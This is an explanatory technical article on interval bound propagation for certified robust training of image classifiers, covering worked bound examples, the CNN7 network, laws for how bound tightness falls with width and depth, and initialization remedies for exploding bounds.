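# Why deeper and wider networks bring little to interval-bound certified training

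## Interval bounds, certified training and the CNN7 network

Certified training methods train neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a computer can later prove that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Most current methods rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer, from the allowed range of inputs. Researchers have tested these methods largely on CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, although other image classifiers have grown far larger.

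### Surviving attacks and being proved robust

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a classifier answer wrongly. Work on certified training usually allows each input value to change by at most ε, the perturbation radius. For images, ε is written as a fraction of 255 because pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows each colour value to shift by up to 8 steps in either direction. The allowed inputs around an image x form a box, in which each input value can vary independently between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. Images in the standard CIFAR-10 dataset have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so the box has 3,072 dimensions.

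A classifier is robust at x if it assigns the correct class to every point of the box. An attack can refute robustness by finding one misclassified point, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. A strong attack, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found no image in the box that a small network misclassified, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

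Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Empirical robustness is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it provably classifies correctly across the whole box. Some papers instead report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Empirical robustness can be far higher than certified accuracy. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) cite an empirical robustness of 57.70% on the ImageNet photographs at ε = 4/255. The best certified accuracy before their work was 9.54%, on shrunken images and at the smaller radius of 1/255. They raised it to 13.30%.

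### The rules of interval bound propagation

IBP needs one rule for linear layers and one for activation functions. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and its input lies in a box with centre c and radius r, where the radius is half the length of each interval. The output then lies in a box with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value appears because an output is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper end and every input with a negative weight at its lower end. Each input then adds its radius times the size of its weight, whatever the sign. Convolutions are linear too and follow the same rule. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to the lower and the upper bound separately.

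Suppose a network has two inputs, at 0.5 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The first neuron subtracts the second input from the first. The second neuron adds the two inputs and subtracts 0.6. In matrix form, W has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and b is (0, −0.6). The new centre is (0.3, 0.1) and the new radius is (0.2, 0.2), so the first neuron lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second between −0.1 and 0.3. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged because that neuron is active for every allowed input. The second neuron is unstable, meaning its interval contains zero, so ReLU cuts the interval to [0, 0.3].

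A classifier's final layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The correct class has logit yₜ. If the upper bound on yᵢ − yₜ is negative for every wrong class i, the bounds prove that the classifier predicts the correct class at every point in the box.

Suppose the correct class in the example has the logit h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the two neurons after ReLU, and the only other class has the logit h₂. IBP bounds the correct logit between 0.1 and 0.8 and the wrong one between 0 and 0.3. The highest wrong logit minus the lowest correct one is 0.2, so the proof fails. But the network is robust, because the wrong logit minus the correct one is always −h₁, which never exceeds −0.1. The IBP bound is too loose because it sets h₂ to 0.3 in one logit and to 0 in the other, and h₂ can't have both values for the same input.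 Gowal and colleagues avoid this particular error by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction and bounding the difference directly, which here gives an upper bound of −0.1 and certifies the prediction.

Merging removes this kind of error only in the last layer. It also arises in earlier layers, because a box contains combinations of neuron values that no input produces, and the bounds on every later layer are computed as if those combinations could occur. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small network whose largest true logit difference is −0.3, while IBP computes an upper bound of 0.6. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses the same figures and adds that the optimal box, the smallest box containing everything the network can output, would be enough for a proof. It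 measures the loss of precision by tightness, the radius of the optimal box divided by that of the IBP box.

In exchange, IBP is fast. Bounding a whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice, so it can be done at every training step.

### The IBP loss

An ordinary classifier learns by minimizing the cross-entropy loss,

ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ)),

with the sum running over the wrong classes. The IBP loss puts the upper bound of each difference in place of the difference itself. With separate bounds on the logits, as Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, write it, the exponent becomes the upper bound of the wrong logit minus the lower bound of the correct one. Cross-entropy rises with every difference, so the IBP loss is at least as large as the loss at any point of the box.

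For the two-neuron network, the loss is 0.554 on the unperturbed input and 0.644 at the worst allowed input. The IBP loss is 0.798 with separate logit bounds and 0.644 with the merged last layer. The merged bound matches the exact worst case only because the example is so small.

Müller and colleagues split each bound in this loss into the logit difference at the centre of the box and the radius around it. Lowering the difference improves accuracy, and shrinking the radius improves robustness. These aims generally conflict because robustness requires the network to ignore fine detail that helps it classify.

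Gowal and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss and raised ε slowly from zero to its target, a phase now known as warm-up. They reached a verified error of 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 78.22% for their baseline, an earlier method that used more elaborate bounds. The result surprised researchers because IBP is among the loosest bounding methods. Its bounds on an arbitrary network are often useless, but training on them changes the network until they become informative.

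### Adversarial training and the hybrid losses

Adversarial training approaches the worst case from the other side. For each training image it runs an attack and then trains on the perturbed image that the attack returns. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of the box, moves every input value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value that has left the box back to the edge. In symbols, one step is

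xₙ₊₁ = Π(xₙ + η · sign(∇L(xₙ))),

where η is the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π the projection onto the box.

Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the loss at the point PGD reaches cannot exceed the true worst case. IBP training minimizes an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) starts from this contrast. Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks well and keep more natural accuracy, but verifiers can rarely prove much about them in reasonable time. Networks trained on the IBP loss are easy to certify but noticeably less accurate on ordinary images.

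Hybrid losses combine IBP bounds with adversarial examples:

- SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, first runs an attack and then applies IBP only to a small box of radius λε around the adversarial example, moved if necessary so that it stays inside the full box. With λ near 0 it approaches adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is plain IBP training.
- MTL-IBP is a weighted sum of the two losses, (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP, where L_adv is the loss on the adversarial example.
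- Exp-IBP multiplies the losses and uses the weights as exponents: L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α.

De Palma and colleagues, who introduced MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, found that the best weight α on the interval-bound loss depends strongly on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP gave its best trade-offs with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and around 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Its advantage over plain IBP was smaller at the larger radius, where the gain in certified accuracy almost vanished. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.11% natural and 63.24% certified accuracy, compared with 68.06% and 56.18% for the best IBP result in their comparison, which came from a network twice as wide. At 8/255, MTL-IBP reached 53.35% and 35.44%, compared with 48.94% and 34.97% for IBP. Any explanation of why larger networks disappoint has to take the radius into account, because a hybrid loss places far less weight on the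 interval bounds when the radius is small.

### Certifying the trained network

A hybrid loss is generally not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. That proof is done after training and need not use IBP. IBP is an incomplete verifier. It proves robustness for an input if its upper bound on every logit difference is negative, and is otherwise inconclusive. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

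Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute bounds that are tighter than IBP's but slower to compute. If these bounds are inconclusive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two branches, one where the neuron outputs zero and one where it passes its input through unchanged. The neuron is linear within each branch, which makes the bounds tighter. The verifier bounds both branches and splits any that remain undecided, while attacks search for a counterexample. The exact problem is NP-hard and the number of branches can grow exponentially, so researchers set a time limit for each image and do not count undecided images as certified.

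The gain from branch and bound again depends on the radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 reaches a certified accuracy of 51.35% with incomplete verification alone and 63.24% with branch and bound. At 8/255, branch and bound raises it only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed about 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks for the smaller radius. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change the ranking of the best trade-offs. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network, and each verification step takes more computation for larger networks.

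### CNN7, layer by layer

CNN7 has five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The sizes below are for CIFAR-10. The last column lists the number of inputs to each neuron, which matters for IBP because the radius |W|r is a sum over all of them.

| Layer | Type | Stride | Output | Inputs per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 1 | 32 × 32 × 64 | 27 |
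| 2 | Convolution, 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 1 | 32 × 32 × 64 | 576 |
| 3 | Convolution, 128 filters of 3 × 3 | 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 576 |
| 4 | Convolution, 128 filters of 3 × 3 | 1 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 1,152 |
| 5 | Convolution, 128 filters of 3 × 3 | 1 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 1,152 |
| 6 | Fully connected, 512 neurons | – | 512 | 32,768 |
| 7 | Fully connected, one neuron per class | – | 10 | 512 |

Batch normalization and then ReLU follow every layer except the last. Batch normalization rescales the layer's outputs to a stable mean and variance. After training, it is a fixed scaling and shift, so the linear rule of IBP covers it. The network has about 230,000 hidden neurons and 17 million parameters, about 16.8 million of which are in the first fully connected layer.

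CNN7's layout comes from the largest of three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2018, which had no batch normalization. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, added batch normalization after every hidden layer, giving the version now in use. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) chose CNN7 for the main experiments in their benchmark, *CTBENCH*, saying that it had done uniformly better across settings. This somewhat overstates the 2021 results, where its margin over one residual network was small. For TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 × 64 pixels, they double the stride of the last convolution to save computation.

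Researchers have kept using CNN7 through several generations of training methods. Kaulen and colleagues call it the de facto standard for evaluating certified training and run their main comparison on it. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces a new training method but uses the same network as earlier work.

### The puzzle of extra capacity

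Larger networks have brought only small gains in IBP-based certified training, whereas in standard training they usually classify images better, given enough data and a suitable design. Certified training might be expected to need the extra capacity even more, since the network must give the right answer on a whole box around each image. Mao and colleagues found that greater width, meaning more channels or neurons per layer, improved the best certified accuracies, but greater depth did not.

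Loose bounds can explain at most part of why extra depth and width bring little. IBP can lose more information with each added layer, but widening an untrained network also loosens its bounds, and width still helps a little after training.

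## How interval bounds loosen as an untrained network gets wider and deeper

Before training, interval bounds on a wide or deep network are usually far too loose to prove anything. For networks with random weights, simple formulas describe how much the bounds loosen. Widening a network loosens its bounds at a moderate rate, while each added layer multiplies the looseness again.

### Lost cancellation

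As in the earlier two-neuron example, the bounds are loose because IBP does not account for how neurons vary together. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) gives a small example. Suppose x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes 1 + x + 2y, so its interval is [−2, 4]. Another computes 1 − x − 2y + z, so its interval is [−3, 5]. If a neuron in the next layer adds the two, IBP adds the endpoints to get [−5, 9]. In the actual sum, the x and 2y terms cancel, leaving 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3. The sum could reach 9 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second.

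Krukowski and colleagues call this the wrapping effect. The term comes from the study of dynamical systems, where a program tracks a set of possible states through time and wraps it in a new box at every step. Each layer of a neural network corresponds to a time step. The layer rotates and stretches the box it receives, so the result is generally not an axis-aligned box. IBP encloses this result in a new axis-aligned box, which adds extra points, and the next layer stretches those points too.

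Researchers still design bounding methods to address this problem. The method in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) bounds combinations of neurons as well as single neurons, such as the combinations that the next weight matrix amplifies most.

Affine arithmetic keeps the relations with less computation. It writes each neuron as a linear formula in the original inputs and turns the formula into an interval only when a bound is needed. In the example, it adds the two formulas first and gets 2 + z, which gives the exact answer [1, 3]. Linear layers cause no error, however many there are, so in purely linear networks all of IBP's looseness comes from forming a new box after every layer. ReLU does cause error when the neuron is unstable, because its output is then not a linear function of the inputs. Affine arithmetic handles this by using a linear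 approximation and adding a new variable for the error.

### Two radii for one linear network

The effect is easiest to measure in a deep linear network, a stack of weight matrices without activation functions. Such a network is no more expressive than a single matrix, but IBP still bounds it layer by layer, and the network's optimal box is easy to compute. W₁ is the first layer's matrix, W_L is the last layer's, and ε is the vector of input radii.

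IBP applies the rule |W|r once per layer. The radius is |W₁|ε after the first layer and |W₂||W₁|ε after the second, so the final result is

IBP radius = |W_L| … |W₂| |W₁| ε.

For the optimal box, multiply the matrices first. The product is one linear layer, and the rule gives the exact range of each output of a single linear layer, so

optimal radius = |W_L … W₂W₁| ε.

The two boxes have the same centre because the biases and the centre of the input enter both calculations in the same way. The calculations differ only in where the absolute value is applied.

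In a two-layer network, the weight that links input j to output i in the product matrix is a sum over the hidden neurons. Each term is the product of the two weights along one path from input j to output i. The optimal radius uses the absolute value of this sum, in which positive and negative terms cancel. IBP sums the absolute values of the terms, so nothing cancels. By the triangle inequality, the IBP radius is at least as large as the optimal radius. The two are equal for every input box only if all paths between any given input and output have the same sign, a condition that Mao and colleagues call propagation invariance. In a network with L layers and d neurons in each hidden layer, d^(L−1) paths join each input to each output, so there are many more chances for signs to differ.

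Tightness (τ) is the ratio of the optimal to the IBP radius for each output. In a linear network whose single output is the difference between two classes' logits, both radii grow in proportion to the perturbation radius ε, so IBP can certify an input only up to τ times the largest ε at which the network is robust. For example, if τ = 0.01 and the network is robust to perturbations up to 8/255, IBP can certify only those below 0.08/255.

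### A two-by-two example

If every layer uses the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the first layer maps the input square to a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). IBP replaces this diamond with the axis-aligned square around it, which has twice the area. The second layer maps the true diamond to a square whose coordinates range from −2 to 2. It maps the IBP square to a diamond with corners at (±4, 0) and (0, ±4), which IBP encloses in a square whose coordinates range from −4 to 4.

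H times H is twice the identity matrix, so two layers double both inputs. Every entry of |H| is 1, so each IBP step replaces both radii with their sum, which doubles them when they are equal.

| Layers | Optimal radius | IBP radius | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 8 | 32 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 1/8 |

Tightness halves with every second layer, although the network has only two neurons per layer and does nothing more complicated than double its inputs.

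Smaller weights don't improve tightness. Dividing H by √2 makes each layer a reflection, which preserves lengths. The optimal radius is then 1 after any even number of layers, while the IBP radius doubles every two layers. Dividing H by 2 instead keeps the IBP radius at 1, but the optimal radius halves every two layers. In both cases, tightness after two layers is 1/2.

The same holds for any linear network. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by c multiplies both radii by |c|, so their ratio doesn't change. Shi and colleagues use "tightness" to mean the absolute width of the IBP box, here called box size, which does depend on the scale of the weights. An initialization can therefore keep box size constant from layer to layer while leaving the bounds just as loose relative to the optimal box.

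### The width law

H is a hand-picked matrix. Networks usually start from random weights, and for these Mao and colleagues derive how tightness depends on width.

This example uses a linear network with two layers and d hidden neurons. Its weights are drawn independently from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviation σ₁ in the first layer and σ₂ in the second. The overall weight from one input to one output is a sum of d products, each of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight.

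For the IBP radius, every product counts with its absolute value. The absolute value of a standard normal variable has the mean √(2/π), so the absolute value of a product of two independent ones has the mean 2/π. The d products together contribute, on average,

(2/π) · d · σ₁σ₂.

For the optimal radius, only the absolute value of the whole sum counts. Hold the d first-layer weights fixed for a moment. The sum is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables. It is therefore normal itself, and its standard deviation is σ₂ times the length of the vector that the first-layer weights form. Its mean absolute value is √(2/π) times that standard deviation. Now let the first-layer weights vary again. A vector of d standard normal variables has the mean length

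μ(d) = √2 · Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large d this is close to √d. The optimal contribution is thus √(2/π) · μ(d) · σ₁σ₂ on average.

Both contributions scale with the input radii in the same way, so these drop out of the ratio, and so do σ₁ and σ₂. What remains is

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d+1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)).

With a single hidden neuron, the tightness τ is 1 because there is only one path, so nothing can cancel. With two neurons, τ is π/4, or about 0.785. Quadrupling the number of hidden neurons halves τ. At d = 500, close to the 512 neurons in CNN7's fully connected hidden layer, τ is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as the optimal one.

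When d terms have random signs, most of their sum cancels, so its typical size grows only like √d. IBP adds the absolute values of the terms, which don't cancel, so its sum grows like d. The ratio between the two therefore grows like √d as layers get wider.

Strictly, τ(d) is the ratio of the two expected radii, which generally differs from the average ratio over many random networks. Mao and colleagues state this distinction explicitly in their November 2026 revision. They also formalized all their theoretical results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

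### The depth law

For deeper networks, Mao and colleagues group the layers in pairs. The width law covers each pair, so the expected value of |W₂W₁| is τ(d₁) times that of |W₂||W₁|, where d₁ is the width between the two layers. By the triangle inequality, every entry of |W_L … W₁| is at most the corresponding entry of

|W_L W_(L−1)| … |W₄W₃| |W₂W₁|.

The pairs are independent, so the expectation of this product is the product of the expectations, and each pair contributes its own factor τ. If L is odd, one layer is left over and contributes no factor. Since τ falls with width, the narrowest hidden layer, of width d_min, has the largest factor. Replacing all the others by it gives

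τ ≤ τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. Tightness therefore falls at least exponentially with depth.

The true value is much lower still, because the triangle inequality throws away the cancellation between different pairs. For normal weights it can be calculated exactly. A layer of independent normal weights turns a vector of length s into a vector of independent normal variables with standard deviation σs, whatever direction the original vector had. The argument behind the width law can therefore be repeated at every hidden layer. The ratio of the expected radii comes out as

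τ(d₁) · τ(d₂) · … · τ(d_(L−1)),

with one factor for each hidden layer instead of one for each pair of layers. The table compares the bound with this exact value for networks whose hidden layers all have the same width.

| Hidden width | 2 layers | 5 layers, bound | 5 layers, exact | 7 layers, bound | 7 layers, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.22 | 0.048 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.011 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
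| 128 | 0.11 | 0.012 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 512 | 0.055 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2,048 | 0.028 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The effect of width depends on depth. Quadrupling the width halves tightness in a two-layer network but divides it by 64 in a seven-layer network, because each of the six hidden layers contributes a factor of 2. For any fixed depth, tightness falls only as a power of the width, whereas each extra layer of 512 neurons divides it by about 18.

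The difference between widening and deepening is largest when both add the same number of weights. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network quadruples the number of weights between its hidden layers and divides tightness by about 8. Quadrupling that number by adding depth, at a constant width of 512, takes 15 more hidden layers and divides tightness by about 10¹⁹.

The result doesn't depend on normal weights in particular. Krukowski and colleagues study random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any lengths. A stack of such matrices is again a random orthogonal matrix, so with n neurons per layer and an input radius of 1, the optimal radius is about √(2n/π) at any depth. The IBP radius grows by that factor at every layer. After L layers, tightness is about

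(π/(2n))^((L−1)/2),

which is also what the exact formula for normal weights gives when the layers are wide. An orthogonal network never enlarges a perturbation, in terms of ordinary length, yet its IBP box grows exponentially.

### From linear to ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches between active and inactive. Around almost any input there is a box small enough that no switch occurs in it. Inside that box the inactive neurons output zero, the active ones pass their values on, and the network acts as a deep linear network without its inactive neurons. Mao and colleagues define local tightness as the tightness of this linear network. In symbols it is

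|W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁W₁| 1 divided by |W_L| D_(L−1) |W_(L−1)| … D₁|W₁| 1,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one, and the final 1 is a vector of ones that stands for equal radii on all inputs. Equivalently, local tightness compares how fast the two boxes start to grow as ε rises from zero.

In the two-neuron network of the previous section, both neurons are active at the centre, so nearby the logit of the correct class is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.6) = 2x₁ − 0.6, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. The optimal interval for this logit has radius 2ε. IBP does not cancel the x₂ terms and gets a radius of 4ε, so local tightness is 2ε/4ε = 1/2.

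This is exact up to ε = 0.05, where the second neuron's lower bound reaches zero. At ε = 0.1 that neuron is unstable. The logit's true range is 0.2 to 0.6, while IBP bounds it between 0.1 and 0.8, so the true tightness is 0.57. Local tightness is off by one eighth here.

For a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, Mao and colleagues find that tightness is higher than in the linear network by a factor that approaches √2 as the hidden layer widens. At a fixed input, each hidden neuron is active with probability 1/2. Flipping the signs of all its incoming weights switches it on or off without changing their sizes, so whether a neuron is active is independent of how large its weights are. ReLU therefore removes a random half of the paths. This halves the IBP radius, which is a sum over paths, but reduces the optimal radius only by a factor of √2, because the optimal radius grows with the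 square root of the number of paths. In effect, a wide ReLU layer has the tightness of a linear layer with half as many neurons. At a width of 500, tightness is 0.079, compared with 0.056 for the linear network.

In the 2024 conference version, Mao and colleagues gave the factor as √2 without saying that this holds in the limit of large width. The revised text has an exact formula for every width, which gives a factor of 1 for a single hidden neuron, about 1.14 for two and 1.413 for 500. They also estimated the factor by random sampling on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and got 1.4167 ± 0.0059 for a fully connected network and 1.4228 ± 0.0368 for a convolutional one, compared with √2 ≈ 1.4142. The proof doesn't allow for convolutions reusing the same weights at many positions, so the agreement in the convolutional case is informative.

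The sign-flip argument applies at every hidden layer, so each of the six hidden layers in a wide seven-layer ReLU network increases tightness by a factor of about √2, for a total factor of about 8. At a width of 512, this raises tightness from 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Tightness therefore falls more slowly with depth when the network uses ReLU, but the depth law keeps the same form.

### Checking local tightness against exact values

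Local tightness describes an infinitely small box, but certification uses boxes of a definite size. To find out how much this difference matters, Mao and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) to compute the true tightness of CNN3, a small three-layer convolutional network. MILP finds the exact range of each output by representing every unstable ReLU as a yes-or-no choice. They used a small network because MILP is far too slow for large ones.

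On MNIST, the average relative error of local tightness was at most about 0.5% for perturbation radii up to 0.05, the radius used in training, and rose to 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for a network trained on adversarial examples, but local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high for one trained with IBP.

These errors are tiny compared with differences of many orders of magnitude. But both checks used trained networks, in which only about 1% of the neurons are unstable at the usual radii. They support local tightness as a measure for such networks but are weaker evidence for untrained ones, where training has not yet pushed neurons away from the point at which they switch.

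### Measured curves

Mao and colleagues also measured local tightness on untrained variants of CNN7 for CIFAR-10, each with and without ReLU. In both the linear and the ReLU networks, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts.

In curves that Mao and colleagues also show on their conference poster, tightness fell from roughly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² as width increased from 16 to 1,024. The exact formula for seven fully connected layers predicts a fall with the cube of the width, or a factor of about 260,000 for this 64-fold increase, so the measured decline is of a similar order. As depth increased from 3 to 13 layers, tightness fell from roughly 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁸, a factor of about 40 for each added layer.

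A separate comparison sets these curves beside the IBP loss of the same untrained networks. Tightness collapsed as the networks grew wider and deeper. The IBP loss barely changed with width and fell slightly with depth, because the networks used the initialization of Shi and colleagues, which holds box size steady. An IBP loss that looks good at the start of training therefore doesn't show that the bounds are close to the network's real range.

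*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues, 2019) provides earlier evidence for the same pattern. Its method replaces each ReLU with a fixed switch that is on if the neuron's upper bound is at least zero. It then multiplies the weight matrices and takes the absolute value only at the end, as in the formula for the optimal box. This restores the lost cancellation, but the bounds hold only on average over random weights, so they may exclude outputs that a particular network can produce.

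As Alsubaihi and colleagues added hidden neurons to random two-layer ReLU networks, the IBP intervals kept getting wider relative to these estimates. Depth had a much stronger effect. In fully connected networks with 500 neurons per layer, the IBP interval could be more than a million times as wide as the estimate by the tenth layer. The estimated intervals are on average at least as wide as the true ones, so this ratio, if anything, understates how loose IBP is.

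The gap remains after ordinary training. Alsubaihi and colleagues trained a small network to about 99% accuracy on MNIST and checked their estimated intervals against those from an exact solver. At radii of 0.01 and 0.02, the estimated intervals fully contained the exact ones, and the IBP intervals were 17 and 15 times as wide as the estimates.

Krukowski and colleagues found the same on inputs close to the boundary between two classes. In conventionally trained networks, IBP's bounds on a class probability already spanned 0 to 1 at moderate perturbation sizes, while affine arithmetic still gave useful bounds. On the larger MNIST networks, the affine intervals were close to the range of outputs at 1,000 random points in the input box, which is a lower limit on the true range. Much of the width of IBP's intervals therefore came from the bounding method and not from the networks.

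### Where the linear theory stops applying

The exact formulas hold for fully connected layers with random, independent, mean-zero weights and for boxes that cross no activation boundary, but each of these conditions fails somewhere in practice.

At realistic radii, the IBP box in a deep untrained network soon becomes so wide that almost every interval contains zero. Under local tightness, about half the neurons are off and half pass on their full interval. In a very wide box, ReLU instead maps an interval of roughly [−r, r] to [0, r], which halves the radius of every neuron. The sum of the radii over many neurons is about the same either way, so the IBP radius keeps growing at nearly the predicted rate. Once many neurons actually switch within the input box, no simple formula gives the radius of the optimal box, and exact computation is feasible only for small networks.

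A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on a small patch of the layer below, so the number of paths from a pixel to a neuron varies with their positions. The relevant width is neither the number of channels nor the number of neurons in the layer. For CNN7, the measured curves support the general form of both laws, in which bounds loosen as a power of the width and exponentially with depth, but the numbers in the table above apply only to fully connected networks.

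The laws depend most on the assumption that weight signs are random, as they are at initialization. If all weights were positive, every path would have the same sign, nothing would cancel, and tightness would be 1 at any width and depth. Training can change the signs, and training on the IBP loss raises tightness by many orders of magnitude.

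## Initialization, batch normalization and warm-up as remedies for exploding bounds

With ordinary random weights, the absolute width of IBP intervals, or box size, grows so much from layer to layer that the IBP loss of CNN7 can start near 100,000, compared with 2.3 for a network that guesses evenly among ten classes. Shi and colleagues introduced the remedies that most later work uses: a rescaled initialization, batch normalization after every hidden layer, and two penalty terms during warm-up.

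### The difference gain

A linear layer turns input interval radii r into output radii |W|r, so a layer with random weights and n inputs per neuron multiplies the average interval width by n · E|W|, where E|W| is the mean absolute weight.

In a hidden layer, the inputs have usually passed through a ReLU, which halves the average width. To see why, take a neuron with the interval [−0.1, 0.3], which ReLU cuts to [0, 0.3]. Flipping the signs of the neuron's weights gives the mirror image, [−0.3, 0.1], which ReLU cuts to [0, 0.1]. The two remaining widths, 0.3 and 0.1, add up to the original 0.4. The same holds for any interval, and random weights make both versions equally likely, so on average half the width remains. One layer therefore multiplies the average interval width by

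(n/2) · E|W|,

which Shi and colleagues call the difference gain.

Xavier initialization is a common default. The form used here draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, so the mean absolute weight is 1/(2√n) and the gain is √n/4. For CNN7's first fully connected layer, where n = 32,768, the gain is 45.25.

Shi and colleagues measured the gains below on CNN7's layers. The last column multiplies them over its six hidden layers.

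| Initialization | Formula | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | √n/4 | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
| Orthogonal | – | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 | 2.5 × 10⁶ |
| Kaiming (uniform) | √(6n)/4 | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 | 3.3 × 10⁷ |
| IBP initialization | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The true growth is twice the figure in the last column because no ReLU halves the intervals before the first layer. With Xavier weights and pixel values between 0 and 1, an input interval of width 16/255 (ε = 8/255) grows to about 19,000 in the last hidden layer and about 108,000 in the logits. The IBP loss is also roughly 108,000. Differences between the logits of two classes are negligible compared with intervals this wide, so the loss is almost the same whichever class is correct.

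Width and depth affect box size differently, as they do tightness. Doubling CNN7's width multiplies the gain of each of five hidden layers by √2, which makes the last hidden intervals about 5.7 times as wide. Adding one 128-channel convolution instead makes them 8.5 times as wide, and adding six makes them about 370,000 times as wide.

### Setting the gain to one

IBP initialization chooses the scale of the weights so that the gain is exactly 1. It draws them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the mean absolute weight is √(2/π) · σ. Solving (n/2) · √(2/π) · σ = 1 gives

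σ = √(2π)/n.

The weights now shrink in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of Xavier initialization. In CNN7's first fully connected layer, σ is about 0.00008, compared with 0.0032 for Xavier. Without batch normalization, this initialization reduces the loss in the example above from about 108,000 to about 3, and adding width or depth does not make the hidden intervals grow.

Unfortunately, smaller weights also shrink the signal, the ordinary variation in a neuron's output from one image to another. Each layer multiplies the signal's standard deviation by about √(π/n), which reduces it by a factor of about 20 million over CNN7's six hidden layers. Kaiming initialization with normal weights keeps the signal steady, but the intervals grow about 20 million times. The ratio between interval and signal is the same in both cases.

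IBP initialization also leaves tightness unchanged, because it only rescales the weights. This is why Mao and colleagues' untrained networks, which used this initialization, had a nearly steady IBP loss even as their tightness collapsed.

### Why interval training switches neurons off

Besides the problem of box size, Shi and colleagues found that IBP training leaves most ReLUs inactive, meaning that the upper bound of their input is at or below zero. An inactive neuron outputs zero for every allowed version of the image.

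Training can easily reduce the IBP loss by pushing neurons below zero, even if they carried useful information, because this shrinks the bounds. An active neuron passes its whole interval to the next layer, where IBP treats it as independent of all the others, and an unstable neuron passes on part of its interval. An inactive neuron passes on an interval of width zero, so it adds nothing to any later box and causes no error.

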